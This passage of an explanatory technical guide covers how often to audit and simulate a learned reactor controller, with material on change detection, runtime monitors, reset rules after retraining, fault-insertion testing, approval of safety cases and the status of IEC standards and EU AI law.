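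The operator can avoid this by making the comparison separately from the audits. Predicting one temperature 10 minutes ahead takes 20 core-seconds, so doing it every 10 minutes would use about 3% of one core's time. With a threshold of 4.5 °C, the test would raise roughly one false alarm a year and detect the shift in about three hours, no matter how rarely the full audits ran.

This comparison would probably miss a slowly drifting thermometer, so engineers need a second cumulative sum for the difference between two thermometers.

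After a repair, the fault may still be there. The documentation for JMP, a statistics program, describes a "head start", which means restarting the sum above zero. This has little effect if the process is working properly but speeds up detection if it isn't. In the series above, a sum that restarted at 1 °C just after the third check would have reached the threshold at the sixth check instead of the ninth.

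### Skipping checks while there is little sign of change

Some observations, such as a full audit or a laboratory analysis of the feedstock, cost too much to repeat every 10 minutes. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) modifies the cumulative sum for such cases by letting it fall below zero. While the sum is negative, the observer skips observations and adds a fixed amount to the sum for each one skipped. The observer resumes when the sum reaches zero. Strong evidence that nothing has changed pushes the sum further below zero, which makes the pause longer.

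Suppose the reactor's sum rises by 0.25 °C for each skipped check. In the series above, the second error takes the sum to −0.60 °C, so the operator skips the third, fourth and fifth checks. The sum then reaches only 1.60 °C at the ninth check. If the tenth error is also 0.7 °C, the alarm comes one check later than before, after seven simulations instead of nine. As long as nothing changed, the operator would skip a little more than half of the checks in the long run.

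Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that skipping observations never raises the false-alarm rate above that of the ordinary test with the same threshold. Skipping also adds at most a fixed amount to the average delay, however high the threshold. In their simulations of a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, using half the observations added a small delay, while using a quarter added about six observation periods. Skipping the same share at random did considerably worse.

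Without a limit on how far the sum can fall, one extremely reassuring observation could start a very long pause, and the worst-case delay would be unlimited. A limit of −1 °C would allow at most four skipped checks in a row. That is still too many for a guard check, because the reactor's ceiling at 95 °C is 14 minutes, so the operator can't skip even one 10-minute check.

The method justifies running fewer audits better than a count of clean hours does, but it would not make audits less and less frequent over time. Each pause depends on the evidence gathered since the previous pause, so audits are no less frequent after a clean year than after a clean week.

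### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

The error rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single look at the data. If the reactor's operator tested new readings every 10 minutes at a 1% error rate, the test would raise about 1.4 false alarms a day. An engineer who instead keeps retesting one growing set of data at the 1% level will also get a false alarm eventually.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the engineer looks at the results. It works like a series of bets. A gambler who starts with €1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. If the gambler reaches €20, the games were probably favourable.

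Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this to a learned proof of safety. A barrier certificate assigns a number B to every state, and this number is at least 1 outside the safe set. If B does not rise on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is no more than B's starting value. A certificate learned from data may be wrong, or may stop being valid when conditions change. The monitor therefore bets that B will rise:

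Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × [1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)]

M is the gambler's money, which starts at 1. The size of the bet is λ, which the monitor must choose before it sees the next state. The monitor bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when B has been falling. To limit false alarms to 5%, it raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

With valid certificates and this threshold, no starting state had a false-alarm rate above 0.9%. When Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made one certificate invalid, 47% of runs raised an alarm under a stricter threshold, although none left the safe set. An alarm therefore means the safety argument no longer holds, which is a good reason to return to frequent checks but not always to shut down.

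They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm whose learned controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand, and the arm stopped when the monitor raised an alarm. The three versions of the monitor differ in how much evidence they require early in a run.

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm, out of 180 | Faulty runs that left the safe workspace |
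|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 83 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The test raised no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs at any setting. But some faults drove the arm out of its workspace in less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. An operator can use this kind of test to decide when to reset the schedule, but not to replace a guard check.

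The guarantee covers only one run of the monitor. If the reactor's monitor restarted every day with a 5% limit, it could raise about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the operator could divide the 5% among 365 days. M would have to reach 7,300 instead of 20, which takes about three times as many equally successful bets.

### Evidence from an older version

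Under the standard IEC 61508, operating experience counts only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, object that this discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. In their method, the assessor gives a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the result is the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

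That probability needs its own evidence. It can be high if engineers removed known faults and changed nothing else, or added an independent safety device, because the new system can then fail only where the old one did. It can also be high if the same system moves to easier conditions. A high probability is harder to justify after retraining, which can change the controller's actions in every state, including those it handled well. The supplier's history gives a rough estimate. If 3 of the last 20 retrained versions did worse in audits than their predecessors, the probability would be about 85%.

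Salako and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that moves to a second city. The developer wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Beforehand, it is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city. If it ignores the record from the first city, it needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident in the second. If it is 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, 460 million miles without a fatal accident in the first reduce the requirement to about 17 million. If it is only 80% confident, the old record doesn't reduce the requirement.

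A longer old record can even increase the amount of new testing required. With 10 billion clean miles in the first city, their formula requires about 112 million in the second, more than it would with no old record. Such a long record suggests that the car was almost perfect in the first city, but the developer's stated beliefs allow for such a car to be slightly too dangerous in the second. Salako and colleagues consider this belief unreasonable and advise assessors who get this result to look for further evidence that rules it out. Until assessors have that evidence, a very long record from an old controller does not justify extra confidence in a new one.

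### How retraining can weaken the monitor

Even an improvement to the controller can make the whole system less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning and saved its controller at five stages. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, first alone and then with a monitor that detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked. The monitor never changed. Its coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

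In the lightest traffic, training reduced the controller's own crashes from 0.95 per kilometre at the first stage to 0.29 at the last, but the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the last version crashed 26% less often than the second when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor.

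An assessor who assumed coverage had not changed since the second version would have underestimated the last version's accident rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change. Their car was still very unsafe, and the monitor could not cause accidents in their tests. The experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

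The reactor could have the same problem. Suppose retraining eliminates most slow overheating but not the wrong settings that raise the pressure without much heating. The temperature switch would then catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. If the share it misses rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the best starting interval would fall to 8.5 minutes, so returning to the original 27-minute interval would not be enough.

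### Full and partial resets

A full reset discards the old record and returns the audit interval to its starting value. A partial reset keeps some of the old clean hours, such as a tenth. The table shows the combined hourly cost of audits and unnoticed faults just after a retraining. It assumes that the retraining follows a clean year and that the temperature switch still works as well as before.

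| Response | Audit interval | Cost if a fault arises every 8,860 hours, as the record suggests | Cost if a fault arises every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 27 minutes | €2.26 | €4.47 |
| Partial reset, keeping a tenth | 84 minutes | €0.79 | €7.70 |
| No reset | 4.2 hours | €0.48 | €21.29 |

If these were the only two possible fault rates, no reset would be cheapest when the chance of the higher rate was below about 2%, the partial reset when it was between about 2% and 31%, and a full reset when it was above about 31%. Few operators could estimate that chance accurately for a retrained controller. A full reset is the better default after retraining because an unnecessary one initially wastes less than €2 an hour, while wrongly keeping the whole record costs about €17 an hour more than the best schedule.

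A partial reset is easier to justify if the change affects only some conditions. If the plant introduces a second feedstock and keeps using the first, the operator can keep a separate record for each. The interval between simulations then depends on which feedstock is in the reactor. If a thermometer fails its calibration, the operator can keep the hours recorded before the last successful calibration and discard the rest.

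The cause of an alarm is often unclear at first, so the operator can return to frequent checks immediately and decide what to do with the record after engineers investigate. If the alarm was false, the operator can resume the old interval. Discarding a clean year by mistake would add about 2,000 audits over the following year, or €2,000 at €1 each. The operator should log every alarm that engineers dismiss, because several in a short time may point to a real change they have not identified. If an audit finds a real fault, engineers should correct it and repeat the audit before the interval starts to grow again, much as nuclear plants do after a failed leak test.

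The cause also determines how many schedules to reset. A faulty thermometer affects one reactor, but all 60 reactors should return to frequent checks if the fault is in a policy they share.

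## A complete schedule, and how to test and approve it

Shift staff can't recalculate an interval after every audit. They need a plan with a few fixed stages, clear rules for moving between them, and tests that can stop a move.

### The reactor's schedule

The schedule has four stages. T is the latest temperature reading in °C.

| Clean hours | Time between audits | Audits in the stage | Longest time between guard checks |
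|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 | 25 minutes | 720 | 109 − T minutes |
| 300 to 1,500 | 50 minutes | 1,440 | 109 − T minutes |
| 1,500 to 9,900 | 100 minutes | 5,040 | 109 − T minutes |
| Over 9,900 | 4 hours (cap) | 2,190 a year | 109 − T minutes |

The last column applies the ceiling calculation, with no reserve. Its value is the same in every row because a clean record doesn't raise the ceiling. The independent temperature switch stays in service at every stage, and the audit intervals are justified only while it works.

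Each audit interval is slightly shorter than the interval formula gives at the start of the stage, which is 27 minutes, 54 minutes, 107 minutes and 4.5 hours. In a clean year of 8,760 hours, the operator runs

720 + 1,440 + 4,356 = 6,516 audits

This is about 6,500, compared with about 21,000 at a constant 25 minutes. At €1 per audit, the operator saves about €14,500.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the stages. If the operator also counts the harm from unnoticed faults and averages over the prior, the staged schedule costs 31% less than auditing every 25 minutes but only 7% less than auditing every 57 minutes, the best fixed interval. The stages still concentrate audits in the period when the controller is new and give an approver definite points at which to examine the evidence.

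The four-hour cap takes effect after about 13.5 months. Without it, the formula would lengthen the interval to about 6 hours after another clean year, which would save only about 700 audits a year. In return for those extra audits, the cap limits the delay in finding a fault if the estimated fault rate is much too low.

An hour should count as clean only if the reactor was running and every audit due in that hour ran and passed. An audit that crashed or timed out neither passed nor failed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that components report an "unknown" or degraded status when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a result that may be wrong. The audit program can likewise report such an audit as "unknown" and pause the count of clean hours until the audits work again.

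### Reset events, and one reset in detail

The operator should name the reset events before the first stage begins.

| Event | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the controller | First stage, no clean hours |
| An audit fails, a guard check blocks a dangerous action, or the temperature switch trips | First stage; the count restarts from zero once engineers have corrected the fault and a repeat audit has passed |
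| The plant introduces a new feedstock | First stage for that feedstock; the old feedstock keeps its own count |
| Engineers replace a pump, valve or sensor | First stage until tests show that the new part behaves like the old one |
| A thermometer fails its calibration | The count returns to its value at the last successful calibration |
| A change-detection test raises an alarm, or readings leave the range that audits have covered | First stage until engineers find the cause; the old stage resumes if the alarm was false |

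Suppose engineers retrain the controller after 6,000 clean hours, by which time audits run every 100 minutes. The audit interval returns to 25 minutes the same day. If nothing goes wrong, it rises to 50 minutes at hour 6,300 and to 100 minutes at hour 7,500. Those 1,500 hours take 2,160 audits instead of 900, so the reset costs €1,260. Engineers must also test the new controller together with the temperature switch before they rely on the 25-minute interval.

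Frequent retraining removes much of the saving. A controller retrained every three months needs about 10,300 audits a year, and one retrained monthly needs about 14,800. With yearly retraining, the reactor never reaches the four-hour stage, which requires 9,900 clean hours.

### Replaying the log

Engineers first test the schedule without running simulations, by feeding the plant's logged readings into the scheduling software and recording when it would have started each check. A year of one-minute readings has about 526,000 entries, which a computer can process quickly. Engineers then look for any guard check that would have started after its ceiling and any reset event that the software missed.

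A log from a quiet year contains few hot hours and probably no faulty thermometer readings, so engineers should add artificial stretches of data. In one, the temperature rises by 1 °C per minute from 95 °C. In another, the thermometer sticks at one reading. In a third, the log lists a new controller version but no notice of retraining.

Replay can't show what would have happened if a check had blocked an action, because the logged temperatures result from the actions the plant actually took. To find out, engineers have to run the reactor model forward from the logged state. Replay tests the timing of the schedule, but not whether the audits find faults.

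### Inserting faults at random times

To test the audits, engineers put known faults into a copy of the controller or into the reactor model, never into the plant. They could make the controller open the coolant valve too little above 105 °C, give it temperature readings that are 2 °C too low, or add deposits to the simulated cooling pipes. Someone who did not design the audits should choose the faults, because designers tend to think of faults that their own scenarios already cover.

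Each fault starts at a random moment, and engineers record how long it stays hidden. The table shows how long a fault should stay hidden on average at each stage if every audit has the same independent chance of finding it.

| Time between audits | Average delay if audits find 100% | If they find 80% | If they find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 38 minutes | 75 minutes |
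| 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If each audit had a 50% chance of finding a fault, ten audits would all miss it only about once in 1,000 cases. So if ten audits miss an inserted fault, the audit probably contains no scenario that can trigger it, and engineers need to write one. The test should count such a fault as missed.

Sixty faults are enough for a useful test. If the audits find all 60, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of faults like these. Audits that miss only 1% of faults would fail this test 45% of the time. An operator could allow one miss, but would then need about 95 faults for the same confidence. The operator has to choose between these plans in advance, because adding faults after a miss until the result looks good enough would overstate the confidence.

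If each audit finds 80% of the faults, finding 60 faults takes about 75 audits, so testing all four stages costs only about €300.

Engineers should repeat the test at every stage, because some faults appear only at certain times. Suppose deposits make the cooling too weak only between 1 and 3 p.m., when the cooling water is warmest, and each audit starts from the reactor's current state. If audits are at most 100 minutes apart, at least one will always fall within those two hours. Audits every four hours could run at noon and 4 p.m. every day and never find the fault. Engineers can fix this by starting each audit at a random time within its four-hour block, which gives a 50% chance of finding the fault each day.

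### Running the dense schedule in parallel

Inserted faults may not resemble real ones, so engineers should also compare the schedules on the working plant. For the first move, from 25 minutes between audits to 50, this needs no extra computing because every second audit already belongs to the 50-minute schedule. Engineers can set aside the results of the other audits and check what the 50-minute schedule would have missed.

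Before each later move, the operator can return to auditing every 25 minutes for a week, which takes 403 audits. Keeping every second, fourth or tenth result then imitates intervals of 50, 100 and 250 minutes. Comparing these subsets with the full set can reveal faults that come and go and show whether the longer schedule would have delayed an alarm.

If neither schedule finds anything in a week, that is weak evidence. It rules out only fault rates above about one in 56 hours, and it doesn't show that either schedule would have found a fault, so the operator still needs the inserted faults.

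### Results that should block the next stage

The operator should write down the blocking results before testing, when nobody yet has an interest in explaining them away.

| Test | Result that blocks a longer interval |
|---|---|
| Log replay | One guard check after its ceiling, or one reset event that the software ignored |
| Inserted faults | Any of the 60 faults still hidden after ten audits, or an average delay above three-quarters of the new interval |
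| Dense schedule in parallel | A real fault that the dense audits found and the longer schedule would have missed |
| Alarm log | Any alarm whose cause engineers have not established |

The limit on the average delay is three-quarters of an interval, which allows for chance variation in the measured average. The cost model assumes a delay of half an interval, but the delay rises to a full interval if each audit finds only two-thirds of the faults present. With 60 faults, the measured average can then be off by about a quarter of an interval, so audits this weak are unlikely to pass.

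If a test blocks the move, the schedule stays at its current stage while engineers improve the audits. They should then repeat the test with new faults, since the audits may find the old ones only because someone added scenarios for them.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that good results from one component do not show that the whole system behaves correctly. The final test before approval should therefore run the controller, the guard check, the temperature switch and the scheduling software together. For instance, a burst of audits after a reset could delay a guard check that runs on the same computer, and testing each part separately would not reveal this.

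### What an approver should ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. One claim for the reactor could be that audits every 100 minutes find faults within 75 minutes on average. The evidence would be the results of the fault-insertion test. The argument would have to explain why real faults should be as easy to find as inserted ones, and an approver should question that explanation most closely.

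Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case stays largely stable until the next design change, whereas an AI system may change in ways its owner doesn't control. An approver should ask whether the supplier can update the controller remotely. If so, the scheduling software must detect the new version itself. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which doesn't show whether it works for industrial control.

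The approver should also ask for the definition of a failure and confirm that it includes dangerous actions that the guard blocked. A few borderline cases from the log will show how the operator applies the definition.

The operator must also state the prior and where it came from. If it comes from a trial, the approver should see the trial's log and check whether the conditions were normal. The approver can then repeat the calculation with a more cautious prior, such as one equivalent to ten faults in 1,000 hours instead of one in 100. The best interval is then 42 minutes after 1,500 clean hours and 89 minutes after 9,900, and the schedule's intervals of 100 minutes and four hours would cost 39% and 54% more than these. An operator who can't explain why the original prior is better should keep the 50-minute interval for longer.

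The schedule should state how much computing capacity is reserved for a reset, and the approver should test that it is available. Suppose a €1 audit uses 20 core-hours. Audits every 25 minutes then keep 48 cores busy, while audits every four hours need only 5. An operator who gives up the other 43 can't carry out a full reset. The approver should ask for a drill in which someone triggers a reset without warning and measures how long it takes before audits run every 25 minutes. If 60 reactors share a controller, a fault in it could require 2,880 cores at once, so the approver should also check the contract for any rented capacity.

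Winther and Fredriksen note that adding an AI controller and a monitor to a plant with an independent safety function creates more independence claims to document. The approver should see evidence that neither the controller nor the simulation computer can disable the temperature switch, for example through a shared sensor or power supply.

The approver's records should include the log of every check and a history of the schedule. The history should show the clean-hour count, every reset, the version of the audit scenarios, all test results and who approved each stage. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that keeps validated versions of a safety case so that auditors can trace changes. A plant could do this with an archive that operators can add to but not edit.

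Software should be able to shorten the interval automatically, but a person should have to authorise every extension. That person shouldn't report to the manager whose budget pays for the computing, and should be free to keep the schedule at its present stage without proving that a longer interval would be dangerous.

### What the standards require

As of late 2026, none of the main standards or EU laws gives a figure for how often to simulate a learned controller. They set broader requirements, and several are still changing.

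The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, in 2010. A vote on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development at that point.

IEC's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) clarifies how IEC 61508 applies to AI software, which it divides into classes. The draft applies directly to class I, but to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although engineers can still apply its reliability grades to the hardware that runs such software. An approver should ask which class the reactor's controller belongs to before accepting any claim that it meets IEC 61508.

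The draft expresses its targets as failure rates, not check intervals. The lowest rate it allows anyone to claim for a single safety system is 1 failure in 100,000 demands, or 1 in a billion hours if the system works continuously. It also states that people generally can't quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from design mistakes rather than wear. Most of a learned controller's faults are systematic, and the reactor's schedule relies on an estimated rate for them. The schedule can therefore help an operator decide how much to spend on audits when a working guard is in place, but it can't support a claim that the controller itself meets a reliability grade.

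IEC is also revising how the standard treats operating records. It says the seventh part of the third edition has new wording, explanations and examples for equipment that counts as "proven in use". An operator who wants credit for clean hours should compare the schedule with the final text when it is available.

IEC 61511 covers safety systems in the process industry, such as the reactor's temperature switch and emergency cooling, but it gives no frequency for simulating a learned controller. The set of documents IEC has sold since February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

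Work specifically on AI is less advanced. Existing functional safety standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, according to a proposal for a new specification published by BSI, the British standards body. The main document available, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and methods, including the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment under AI control, as in the reactor.

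The new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this material into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, says that the specification's first part also covers conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. According to ISO/IEC, the third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is final, an operator with class II software can't show full compliance with the extra requirements that the draft of IEC 61508 refers to.

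### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Act doesn't specify how often to run checks, so the provider has to justify its own frequency. If the reactor's owner buys the controller from another company, that company is normally the provider and will need data from the plant.

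Whether the controller is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". Under the new definition, this is a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A controller that only improves production could therefore still qualify if its failure is dangerous. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems that only optimise performance will not automatically count if their failure creates no safety risk. An independent temperature switch would help an operator argue that the controller's failure creates no such risk, although the switch itself can fail. The classification also depends on which product laws cover the equipment.

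Systems on the market before the new rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as such a change. An operator who plans to retrain a controller after August 2028 should therefore get legal advice as well as reset the schedule.

High-risk AI in machines follows a separate route because the 2026 amendment moved its technical requirements into the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission has to add these requirements through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028 and reflects the AI Act's rules on monitoring and reporting incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, cautions that the practical effect depends on what this legislation contains. In the meantime, the Regulation's general safety requirements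 apply, but they set no interval for simulating a learned controller. Manufacturers may temporarily rely on standards written for the AI Act where those cover the same requirements.
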